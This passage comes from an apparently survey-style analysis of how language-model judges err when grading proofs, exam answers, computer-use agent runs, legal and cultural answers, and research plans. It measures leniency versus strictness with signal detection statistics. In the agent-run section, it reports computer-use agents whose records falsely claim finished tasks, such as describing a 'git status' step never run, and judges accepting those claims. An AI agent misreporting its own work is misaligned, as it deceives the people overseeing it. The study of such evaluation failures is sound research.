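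Differences in the share of correct proofs could also explain why the inflation changes direction between fields, even if the judges' standards don't vary. The solvers did very well in complex analysis and badly in combinatorics, where the experts passed 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. With DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates, a judge would understate the pass rate by about 10 points in a field where 95% of proofs were correct, and overstate it by about 19 points in one where 40% were. The published figures for fields are average scores rather than pass rates, so their sizes can't be compared with these estimates, but the direction changes as the formula predicts. Separate error rates for each field would show whether the judges' standards vary.

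Each field also has few problems. The combinatorics pass rates are all multiples of one-eleventh, so that field may have only 11 problems, and a handful of unusual ones could change the averages a lot.

### Rigorous-looking text

Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether judges favour proofs that look technical. They correlated each judge's scores with the density of LaTeX, the markup language mathematicians use for formulas. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, but −0.036 for GPT-5.2 Pro, a more accurate judge. If denser LaTeX were a sign of a better proof, GPT-5.2 Pro's scores should have risen with it too, so appearance probably sways the two lenient judges. The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores.

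They call it the "Sycophancy Trap" when a judge rewards authoritative-looking text, and acknowledge that this isn't the usual meaning of sycophancy. The experiment doesn't test for the usual kind, because the prompt told the judge to be a strict academic evaluator and no version of it added or removed a user's opinion of the proof.

Grades on a few problems with false statements look more like deference to whoever wrote the problem. One problem asked for a proof of a half-false claim about minimum spanning trees (the sets of links that connect a network with the lowest total weight). A solver pointed out the error and gave a valid counterexample, but DeepSeek-V3 lowered the score to 0.75 because the solver had not proved the statement as given. However, the prompt told judges to grade exclusively by the rubric, so DeepSeek-V3 may have been following instructions.

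The most surprising disagreements occurred when a solver timed out and returned only the problem and an error message. The experts gave zero, while GPT-5.2 Pro sometimes gave 0.25 or 0.5 for restating the problem. Such scores raise a judge's average but have little effect on the error rates, because they don't count as passes.

### What the stricter rubric changed

GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the standard rubric and 0.67 under the stricter one. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that judges are largely insensitive to the rubric and that better prompts will bring diminishing returns. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experts graded only with the standard rubric. A judge that followed the stricter rubric perfectly would have rejected some proofs the experts passed, and so agreed with them less.

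The error rates are more informative. Under the stricter rubric, every judge in the table became slightly stricter (c rose by between 0.11 and 0.15) but no better at telling correct proofs from wrong ones (d′ fell by 0.06 or less). Without expert grades under the same rules, we can't tell how much stricter the judges should have become.

The judges were still lenient when asked for a plain pass or fail, so the unusual scale isn't the cause. They were also lenient when allowed to write a critique, often describing a substantial flaw and then giving a passing or overly generous score.

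### Naming the error and still giving the marks

The same thing happens with school mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. The judges received a transcription of each answer, the reference solution and a step-by-step marking rubric, and analysed the answer before scoring it. The share of answers on which their scores were off by two points or more still ranged from 26.3% (Qwen 3.5 Plus) to 48.7% (DeepSeek-V3.2). A second human grader who re-marked 50 of the answers was never off by that much.

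These measures don't distinguish grades that are too high from grades that are too low, so they can't show leniency. Mao and colleagues examined the causes of error in the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26 cases, the judge and the human graders disagreed about how many points to deduct for a mistake, often because the judge gave credit for later work built on the mistake. In another 20, the judge deducted too little for a gap in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

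One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, when it equals sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro identified this as a major error but gave 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave 2. Another student checked only the first few terms before concluding that a sequence was geometric, and later left the first term out of a sum. Gemini 3 Pro noted both faults but gave 10 points, compared with the expert's 5. Mao and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a judge can find an error and still deduct too few points for it. In signal detection terms, the judge had the evidence but applied too low a threshold for giving credit.

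Part of the disagreement is about marking policy. Some teachers give credit for sound work that follows from an earlier slip, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same where the experts treated the slip as fatal. Mao and colleagues tried three alternative grading procedures, and all three increased the share of large grading errors. It rose from 28.7% to 34.8% when the judge had to verify the work first, to 33.9% when it had to follow the student's own line of reasoning, and to 31.2% when the grade was decided by a vote across several runs.

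The judges did better on language models' answers to the same 14 problems. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 12.8% of those, less than half its rate on the students' answers. Untidy presentation explains little of the difference. Mao and colleagues had a model rewrite 72 badly misjudged student answers in a standard format, and the grades for 64 of them were still off by at least two points. A judge that performs well on model-written proofs may therefore be much less reliable on proofs written by people.

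### Setups with little or no lean

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built a judge whose overscoring and underscoring nearly cancel out. They had five experts score 435 model-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7, then tested six models as judges with different amounts of help. This could include a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points and the flaws that lose them. The table gives the average difference in points between the judge's score and the experts'.

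| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

The judge was too generous in 21 of the 24 combinations. The marking scheme reduced this inflation much more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme made every judge more generous than the marking scheme alone did, and only o3's grades moved closer to the experts'.

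The help widened the gap between o3's scores for strong and weak proofs, which a change of threshold alone would not do. Without help, o3 over-scored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points. With both kinds of help, it gave strong proofs 0.8 points more than it had without any. Ma and colleagues think a judge without a marking scheme can't tell how much progress a partial proof makes.

The final judge, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both kinds of help and combines the scores. It gave too much credit in 10.8% of cases and too little in 12.2%, which would be 47 and 53 of the 435 proofs. When it gave too much, it had often rewarded a proof for following the structure of the marking scheme even though a central claim was false. Combining five runs makes the score steadier but barely changes the balance between too much and too little credit, because single runs of o3 were already nearly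 unbiased. A rule that several judgments must all pass a proof would instead make acceptance harder.

A judge can be strict even when its errors in each direction are equal in number. Even the best solver earned 6 points or more on fewer than 30% of the problems, so most of the proofs were weak. If 6 points counts as a pass, the base rate is below 30%, and balanced errors imply a P_+ below 0.3. That would put ProofGrader on the strict side of neutral, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro had a P_+ of about 0.81 in *QEDBENCH*. This comparison is rough because the formula is for pass-or-fail verdicts.

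Two features of the study make ProofGrader look better. Ma and colleagues chose the configuration that came closest to the experts' scores on these same proofs, so some of its balance may be luck. The judge also used the same marking scheme as the experts, and its accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues substituted a newly generated one.

ProofAutoGrader, from Luong and colleagues, has a similar design. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the problem, a reference solution and grading guidelines, and gives 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on an easier set of problems and 0.93 on a harder set. As Mistral 7B's trivia grades showed, scores can correlate highly with experts' and still be inflated. Across 840 proofs, the judge and the experts most often disagreed over whether a proof was "incorrect" (0 points) or "partial" (1 point), so many of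 the judge's errors would not turn a fail into a pass. Luong and colleagues nevertheless report that it generally tends to overestimate scores.

Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no bias on the easier task of comparing a final answer with the key. It accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 correct ones. Its leniency on proofs therefore does not extend to all grading.

Gonzalez and colleagues list RefGrader, a 2025 workflow that grades competition proofs in several steps, among the systems that can reach a high correlation with human graders. As with ProofAutoGrader, a high correlation does not show whether the system's errors tend to be grades that are too high or too low.

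GPT-5 did well as a judge in the Open Proof Corpus with much less help. Dekoninck and colleagues gave judges 292 proofs, of which 36% were correct, and asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect. GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time without seeing a solution, close to the 90.4% agreement between people. Even if the other 10.7% were all wrong proofs that it accepted, it accepted at most 17% of the wrong proofs, less than half of GPT-5.2 Pro's rate in *QEDBENCH*. Weaker judges did much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, below the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

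### What differs between the lenient and the balanced setups

The share of proofs that experts passed doesn't explain the contrast. It was about two-thirds in *QEDBENCH* and much lower in the two competition datasets, so if the judges had behaved the same way everywhere, the competition datasets would show more inflation.

The judge's strength matters within each study, but it can't explain the whole gap either, because GPT-5.2 Pro accepted a far larger share of wrong proofs than GPT-5, an older model.

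A detailed marking scheme is the best-supported remedy, because Ma and colleagues compared grading of the same proofs with and without one. It was evidently not sufficient for the judges in *QEDBENCH*, which had rubrics that experts had revised for each problem, or for those in *RealMath-Eval*, which had a rubric and a reference solution. It may not always be necessary, since GPT-5 did well in the Open Proof Corpus without one. When Dekoninck and colleagues added the reference solution there, most judges' accuracy rose or fell by 3 points or less.

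The chance to reason before scoring is a less likely explanation. Judges in *QEDBENCH* had to give their score first, while ProofAutoGrader wrote out its analysis first. But the judges in *RealMath-Eval* also wrote an analysis before scoring, and Gemini 3 Pro still deducted too few marks for errors it had described.

The mathematics and the grading conventions differ too. Olympiad problems usually have one or two standard solutions, and most attempts earn either nearly full marks or almost none, so fewer proofs are borderline than on a scale where 0.75 fails and 0.9 passes. The Open Proof Corpus also used written rules, refined in a pilot of about 300 proofs, for how many omissions a correct proof may contain. University proofs require more judgement about what a reader may take for granted, and a judge can get this wrong even when it follows the argument.

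A judge's leniency can depend on which model wrote the proof. In Ma and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro over-scored its own proofs by 1.42 points and under-scored o3's by 0.09. Three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested graded their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no such effect after allowing for the quality of the proof; the largest effect was 0.03 on their scale from 0 to 1, again for Gemini.

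## Agent runs and professional answers, where judges are sometimes stricter than experts

An agent is a language model that operates a computer, clicking, typing and running commands until it declares the task finished. The judge has to infer from screenshots and the agent's own notes whether the agent actually saved a file or changed a setting. In a proof, by contrast, everything the judge needs is on the page.

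Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, collected 1,019 agent runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, some of them 100 steps long. Three annotators read every step of each run, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. By these labels, 440 runs (43%) succeeded and 579 failed. Under the strict labelling rule, a correct answer still failed if the agent had neither looked it up nor checked it on the computer.

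Twenty-seven models judged the runs. The strongest were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 from spring 2026. Each judge received the task, the agent's written reasoning and actions for the whole run, and the last five screenshots. The prompt included the rule about unchecked answers and a warning that the agent's history might contain false claims of success.

On average, the 27 judges in the published results accepted 23% of failed runs and rejected 7% of successful ones. That is about 4.5 lenient errors for each harsh one. The large share of failed runs explains little of this difference, because a judge with equal error rates would have made only 1.3 lenient errors for each harsh one.

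The hard subset contains 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators disagreed. The table shows results for five judges on both sets, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Set | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | full | 11.1% | 8.9% | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | hard | 30.3% | 30.2% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | full | 19.7% | 2.5% | 2.8 | −0.6 |
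| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | hard | 54.5% | 9.3% | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o | full | 31.0% | 3.2% | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o | hard | 82.8% | 9.3% | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | full | 45.1% | 0.9% | 2.5 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | hard | 97.5% | 2.3% | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | full | 7.8% | 27.0% | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | hard | 22.7% | 69.8% | 0.2 | +0.6 |

On the full set, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 89.7% of the time and Qwen3-VL-235B 74.0%, but their d′ values are almost the same. Most of the gap in accuracy seems to come from their different thresholds for accepting a run. This estimate is rough, because Qwen3-VL-235B rejected only about four successful runs and d′ is very sensitive to such small counts. On the hard set, the two judges clearly differ in sensitivity as well, since Qwen3-VL-235B accepted almost every run, successful or failed.

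The average judge scored 52% on the hard set, and the best scored 69.7%, the same as a judge that rejected every run. These scores understate the judges' ability, because 70% of the hard runs are failures and most of the judges are lenient. If successes and failures count equally, the average judge scores about 60%, while a judge that couldn't tell them apart would score 50%. Sun and colleagues also chose failures whose records read like finished tasks, so the high false-acceptance rates partly result from that selection.

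Four judges (GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and, narrowly, GPT-5) were strict on the full set, meaning they rejected a larger share of successful runs than they accepted of failed ones. GPT-5.2 caught more failures than any other judge, but it also rejected over a quarter of the successful runs, and 70% of those in the hard set. Its d′ on the hard set was close to zero, so its strictness there did not come from being better at telling successful runs from failed ones.

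### The leading mistake

Sun and colleagues used a strong model to sort the judges' wrong verdicts by cause, and people checked the results. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task as done. In the other lenient errors, the agent acted on the wrong target, or a fault in the middle of the run left no trace at the end. When judges wrongly rejected runs, it was usually because the agent took an unexpected route or many detours, or because the final screen did not confirm success.

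Sun and colleagues report that accepting an unfinished task was every judge's most common mistake and made up at least 48% of each judge's errors. That can't be true of GPT-5.2 on the full set, where its published rates amount to about 119 harsh errors and 45 lenient ones. Lenient errors of all kinds were therefore little more than a quarter of its mistakes. The published breakdown shows only seven judges, and the claim may hold only for the more lenient judges.

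Judges also lean lenient outside this dataset. On OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks, 88% of the errors made by eight judges were lenient, even though successful runs outnumbered failed ones and a judge equally likely to misjudge either kind would have made mostly harsh errors. The labels came from checking programs hand-written for each task. These programs sometimes fail a successful run, so some of the apparent lenient errors may be correct verdicts.

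Judges were also generous about the quality of successful runs. When Sun and colleagues asked them whether an agent had done anything beyond its task, such as changing a setting nobody had mentioned, they gave almost every run the top rating. The judges ranked runs by quality better than their ratings suggested, which again points to a badly placed threshold.

### The agent's account and the screen

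Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to judges relying on the agent's account of its own work. They changed one part of the judge's input at a time to see what affected the verdict.

| Change to the judge's input | Average change in accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
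| Show a different selection of screenshots | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Run the same judge again with some randomness | almost none | 6–9% |

Changing the screenshots therefore had no more effect than chance variation in the judge's output. Varying their number from 1 to 16 also did not consistently help or hurt.

This comparison is uneven, however, because one change removed all of the text, while every screenshot condition kept at least one image. The results show that additional screenshots add little, but they don't show that judges neglect the screen. The text also made the judges more accurate on average. If the agent's claims were the main source of lenient errors, removing its reasoning should have reduced those errors, but Sun and colleagues report only the change in overall accuracy.

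Other evidence fits their explanation better. In the hard set, judges had more trouble catching failures in which the agent misread the screen or carried out an action badly than failures of planning, which are visible in the text. Several judges accepted a run in which the agent described a step that required the command "git status", although the terminal showed neither the command nor any output. In another run, a spreadsheet formula returned zero although the visible data were not zero.

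A more direct test would change only the agent's closing claim. Cai and colleagues ran a similar test with questions about images and found that adding a justification made judges accept more answers, both correct and wrong.

The limited view may matter in long runs. On OSWorld, the false-acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37% once runs passed 16 steps, and Sun and colleagues point out that five final screenshots can't confirm everything in a long task. The human annotators saw all of them. But judges with up to 16 screenshots did no better on OSReward, so giving judges more images is unlikely to be a sufficient remedy. (Sun and colleagues also trained their own, less lenient judges, called OS-Shepherd.)

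### Arabic dialect and culture

Experts often write a rubric for grading professional answers. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. One native-speaking expert graded each of 302 answers from three models. Five judges then applied the same rubrics, and no judge graded an answer from its own company's model.

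For each judge, Abdoli and colleagues published the average difference between its scores and the experts', and the average absolute difference. Half the sum of the two is the average overscoring per answer, and the rest of the average absolute difference is underscoring. All values are in percentage points of the maximum score.

| Judge | Average difference | Average size | Overscoring | Underscoring |
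|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.1 | 10.2 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.0 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.1 | 11.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +6.6 | 12.4 | 9.5 | 2.9 |

Four of the five judges were lenient, by 2 to 7 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7 Plus wrongly awarded more than three times as many points as they wrongly withheld. Grok 4.3 made large errors in both directions that nearly cancelled out.

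Part of this leniency comes from the rubrics. Each one has positive criteria, which are the same for every answer to a question, and penalties, which the expert wrote after reading that specific answer. One question was what Iraqis call their 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes. The expert added six penalties for one model's answer, one of which took off six points for giving the nickname of a much smaller sum. The maximum was 37 points, so a judge that missed this penalty would overscore the answer by 16 percentage points.

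The expert listed only errors that they had already found, so a judge could miss a penalty but never add one, and on those items it could err only by being too lenient. This makes GPT-5.4's slightly negative average more striking, since all of its underscoring must have come from the positive criteria.

### Research plans

Judges were much stricter than experts in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to write research plans and had 25 machine-learning experts assess plans for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. A language model had extracted ten criteria for each goal from a published paper. GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the same plans.

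When most experts said that a plan met a criterion, the judges disagreed 51% to 78% of the time (the false-rejection rate). When most experts said that it did not, the judges disagreed 2% to 11% of the time (the false-acceptance rate).

On the trained model's plans, GPT-5-Thinking had a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about +1.1. The lenient judge from the study of programming feedback had the same d′ but a c of −1.2. The two judges were about equally poor at separating good work from bad, but GPT-5-Thinking failed most borderline work, while the lenient judge passed most of it.

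The difference probably has more to do with the rules than with the judges. For each criterion, the judges had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, on matters such as specific detail, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost, and any violation failed the criterion. The experts "were generally lenient", according to Goel and colleagues, and passed a criterion if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. Even a perfect judge that followed the stricter rule would often have disagreed with the experts.

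Goel and colleagues had found earlier that small models were too lenient when they graded the criteria directly, and made their training judge stricter by telling it to list weaknesses first. Those models were different from the three in the expert comparison, but the experience suggests that the grading procedure can change whether a judge is too lenient or too strict.

### Legal answers

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three language-model judges with practising lawyers. Three attorneys applied 341 rubric items to 45 model-written answers to legal research questions and, by majority vote, passed 67.7% of the items. The paper reports lenient and harsh errors as shares of all items. Dividing the lenient share by the share of items the attorneys failed, and the harsh share by the share they passed, gives the two error rates.

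| Judge | Lenient errors, share of all items | Harsh errors, share of all items | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 9.7% | 9% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 10% | 15% |

By error rate, GPT-5.4 was lenient and the other two judges were strict. Drozdov and colleagues describe even GPT-5.4 as mildly strict, and the judges did make between 1.3 and 3.3 harsh errors for each lenient one. But there were about twice as many correct items as wrong ones, so the judges had more chances to make harsh errors. All of these leanings are uncertain because there were only about 110 wrong items, which gives the false-acceptance rates margins of roughly 5 to 7 points.

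Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as the judge for their benchmark because its pass rate was closest to the attorneys'. The choice matters because an answer counts as correct only if it passes every item, about nine on average. One harsh error therefore fails a fully correct answer, while a lenient error changes the result only if the judge passes all the other items. If GPT-5.4's harsh errors were independent, a fully correct answer with nine items would pass only 38% of the time. But its overall verdicts matched the attorneys' on 86.7% of answers, so its harsh errors must be concentrated in a few answers or in answers that failed anyway.

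The judge in *Beyond Case Law*, whose error rates of 3% and 15% appeared earlier, was more clearly strict. Lenient errors made up 0.9% of its verdicts and harsh errors 10.8%, or 12 harsh errors for each lenient one. About 70% of the answers were correct, so equal error rates would have produced a ratio of only about 2.4. The questions were ones the public had asked the Korean fire agency about its regulations. Answering one often means following a chain of references. For instance, whether a storey counts as windowless depends on its floor area, which a different decree defines. An answer may reach the right conclusion but leave out some of the references, and a judge and a human grader can easily disagree about whether to pass it.

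### The directions side by side

The table combines this section's studies with four earlier results. A judge is classified as "lenient" if its false-acceptance rate is higher than its false-rejection rate, except on the Arabic test, where the classification is based on average scores.

| Task | Judge | Reference or rubric | Base rate | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
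| Programming feedback | typical of 14 models | neither | 92.5% | 75% | 4% | lenient |
| Computer-use runs | average of 27 models | neither | 43% | 23% | 7% | lenient |
| Computer-use runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | neither | 43% | 20% | 2.5% | lenient |
| Computer-use runs | GPT-5.2 | neither | 43% | 8% | 27% | strict |
| University proofs | GPT-5.2 Pro | rubric | 68% | 38% | 9% | lenient |
| Arabic culture and dialect | four of five models | rubric with known errors | not recoverable | not recoverable | not recoverable | lenient |
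| Arabic culture and dialect | GPT-5.4 | rubric with known errors | not recoverable | not recoverable | not recoverable | slightly strict |
| Legal research | GPT-5.4 | rubric | 68% | 17% | 10% | lenient |
| Legal research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | rubric | 68% | 9% | 14% | strict |
| Legal research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | rubric | 68% | 10% | 15% | strict |
| Research plans | three models | rubric and guidelines | about 80% | 2–11% | 51–78% | strict |
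| Fire-safety statutes | one model | official answer for the human graders | about 70% | 3% | 15% | strict |
| Quiz questions, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | reference | 70% | 9% | 4% | lenient |
| Quiz questions, 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | reference | not reported here | 2.7% | 19.8% | strict |

A model's leniency evidently varies from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was eight times as likely to accept a failed computer run as to reject a successful one, but on legal research it was somewhat more likely to reject a correct item than to accept a wrong one. GPT-5.2 was strict on computer runs, while the related GPT-5.2 Pro was lenient on proofs.

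Most of the strict results come from tasks where someone had written down what a correct answer must contain. A possible reason is that a judge checking for a required element rejects the answer if it can't find that element, even when the answer expresses it in unexpected words. When a judge has to find mistakes on its own, overlooking one leads it to accept the answer instead. The penalties in the Arabic test fit this explanation, because the judge there is looking for errors and gives a higher score when it misses one. The proofs fit it too, since a rubric helps but the judge still has to notice a false step.

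The table can't establish this explanation. The studies differ in task, judge, grading rule and difficulty as well as in the help given to the judge, and any of these differences could change whether a judge is stricter or more lenient than human graders. GPT-5.2 was strict on computer runs without a rubric, and GPT-4 Turbo was slightly lenient even with a reference answer. Comparisons on the same answers provide better evidence. For example, Ma and colleagues found that a marking scheme removed most of the inflation in judges' grades for proofs.

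### When the human graders disagree

Mistakes in the human labels could again explain some gaps, but random mistakes can't explain the largest ones. If 5% of the labels in OSReward were wrong at random, a perfect judge would appear to accept about 4% of failed runs and reject about 7% of successful ones, so it would look slightly strict. The average judge accepted 23% of failed runs. Random mistakes also can't explain why judges rejected more than half of the research-plan criteria that experts had passed.

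Human graders often disagree with one another, though. The three annotators in OSReward were unanimous on only 75% of runs, and any two of them agreed 83.3% of the time. The attorneys in *Legal Research Bench* agreed with one another at almost the same rate, 83.4%. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that all three judges did better than this human baseline, since the judges matched the majority of attorneys on 86.5% to 87.4% of items.

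That conclusion compares two different measures of agreement. When three people split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so 83.4% agreement between pairs means that the attorneys split on about a quarter of the items. The average attorney was therefore in the majority about 92% of the time, more often than any of the judges. This comparison slightly favors the attorneys because each attorney's own vote counts towards the majority. A fair test would compare a judge and an attorney against the same group of other attorneys.

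Differences in standards are harder to deal with than random mistakes, because extra labels from the same graders do not remove them. Abdoli and colleagues found that their Egyptian experts graded more leniently than their Iraqi experts. Per answer, the Iraqi experts recorded terms or customs attributed to the wrong culture about 117 times as often as the Egyptian experts did. They recorded invented facts, which leave less room for judgement, only 1.7 times as often. A judge with one consistent standard could therefore look lenient on Iraqi answers and strict on Egyptian ones.

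In an extreme case from a Thai bar exam, three examiners gave the same answer 1, 7 and 8 points. A judge that gave it 5 would be stricter than two examiners and more lenient than the third. It would seem almost unbiased compared with their average of 5.3, but strict compared with their middle score of 7. The direction of the judge's error on such an answer depends on how the researchers combine the human scores.

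OSReward's procedure reduces this problem because senior reviewers discussed each disputed run instead of voting. When they re-examined 373 candidates for the hard set, they still had to correct 18 labels. Sun and colleagues note that trained annotators had also misjudged the hard runs at first, but do not report whether those first verdicts were mostly too generous. If they were, part of the judges' leniency may come from run records that people also find convincing on a first reading.

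## Experiments that give or withhold the correct answer

Judges seem to grade more strictly when they have information about what a correct answer must contain, but the tasks that suggest this also differ in many other ways. A better-controlled experiment has one judge grade the same answers twice, once with the reference answer in the prompt and once without it. If the verdicts change more than they would if the judge graded the answers twice with the same prompt, the reference caused the change.

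A judge that doesn't know the correct answer is less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it tends to accept more wrong answers and also reject more right ones. This alone doesn't predict leniency, because the judge leans lenient only if its threshold for accepting an answer is also low.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, ran the experiment in three languages. They first tested what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained the reference answer and where it appeared. Without the reference, the judges tended to give credit for wrong answers. Adding it flipped as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though this maximum is a poor guide to the typical effect. The changes generally agreed with human labels on a subset of the answers.

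### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested the link between a judge's knowledge and its grading more directly, by checking whether each judge could answer the questions it graded. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people graded each answer, failing it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear majority verdict.

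Five of the six models then served as judges. The experts had already graded each judge's own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had not. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts as kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, human reference | Not solved, no reference | Not solved, judge's own answer as reference | Not solved, human reference |
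|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions they had not solved, the judges did little better than chance without a reference, and a human-written reference greatly increased their agreement with the experts. Over all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference (0.63) agreed with the experts more than the much stronger GPT-4o did without one (0.47). Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had also noticed in *Reference-Guided Verdict* that models could grade accurately with a reference even when they had answered the question wrongly themselves.

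The comparison between solved and unsolved questions is harder to interpret than the one between grading with and without a reference. Questions that one model gets wrong are probably hard for others too, so the two sets differ in their share of correct answers, which affects kappa. The answers to an unsolved question also include the judge's own wrong answer. Judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, especially when they had no reference or used their own answer as one. A judge could do this without favouring its own answers, because the error that led it to give a wrong answer would also lead it to accept that answer. Either way, this limits how much answering the question first can improve a judge's grading.

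The content of the reference matters more than its presence. On the questions GPT-4o had solved, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with a human-written one and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had verified. It was 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, but only 0.21 with a subtly wrong one, mainly because the judges then rejected correct answers. Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the maths and reasoning questions. One gave the area of a triangle as zero when it was 3.

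Kappa can't show whether judges become more lenient when they lack the answer. Krumdick and colleagues report that human references reduced both lenient and harsh errors, as one would expect if the references mainly improved sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about the threshold in *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages*, which found that models tend to give higher scores when they are less confident. That fits a habit of accepting when unsure, but it is only a correlation, and the language of the text still predicted the score after the study accounted for uncertainty.

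### Both error rates with and without the key

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured both error rates on 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells. A program used a database of 45,441 experimental devices to compute the correct answers to 755 questions. Typical questions asked for a median efficiency or the number of papers meeting some condition. Qwen3-14B answered each question in six ways: from memory, with passages from four kinds of literature search, and with passages plus queries to the database. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct.

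Three judges graded every answer under three conditions: with the answer key and the permitted margin of error, with the material the answering system had retrieved, and with neither. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded 300 answers a second time without the key, it repeated 97.3% of its verdicts, so chance accounts for little of the differences below. The values of d′ and c come from the published error rates.

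| Judge | Shown to the judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 5.1 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 1.8 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | neither | 11.1% | 30.7% | 1.7 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 2.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.8 | +0.1 |
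| Qwen3-14B | neither | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | key | 17.0% | 7.3% | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | neither | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.6 | −0.5 |

Without the answer key, all three judges accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones. Most of the change came from lower sensitivity. The judges' threshold for accepting an answer, c, also fell by about 0.2, a small move towards leniency. If Qwen3-8B had lost as much sensitivity but kept the same c, its false-acceptance rate would have risen from 17% to about 49%. The lower c accounts for the remaining 9 points of the actual increase.

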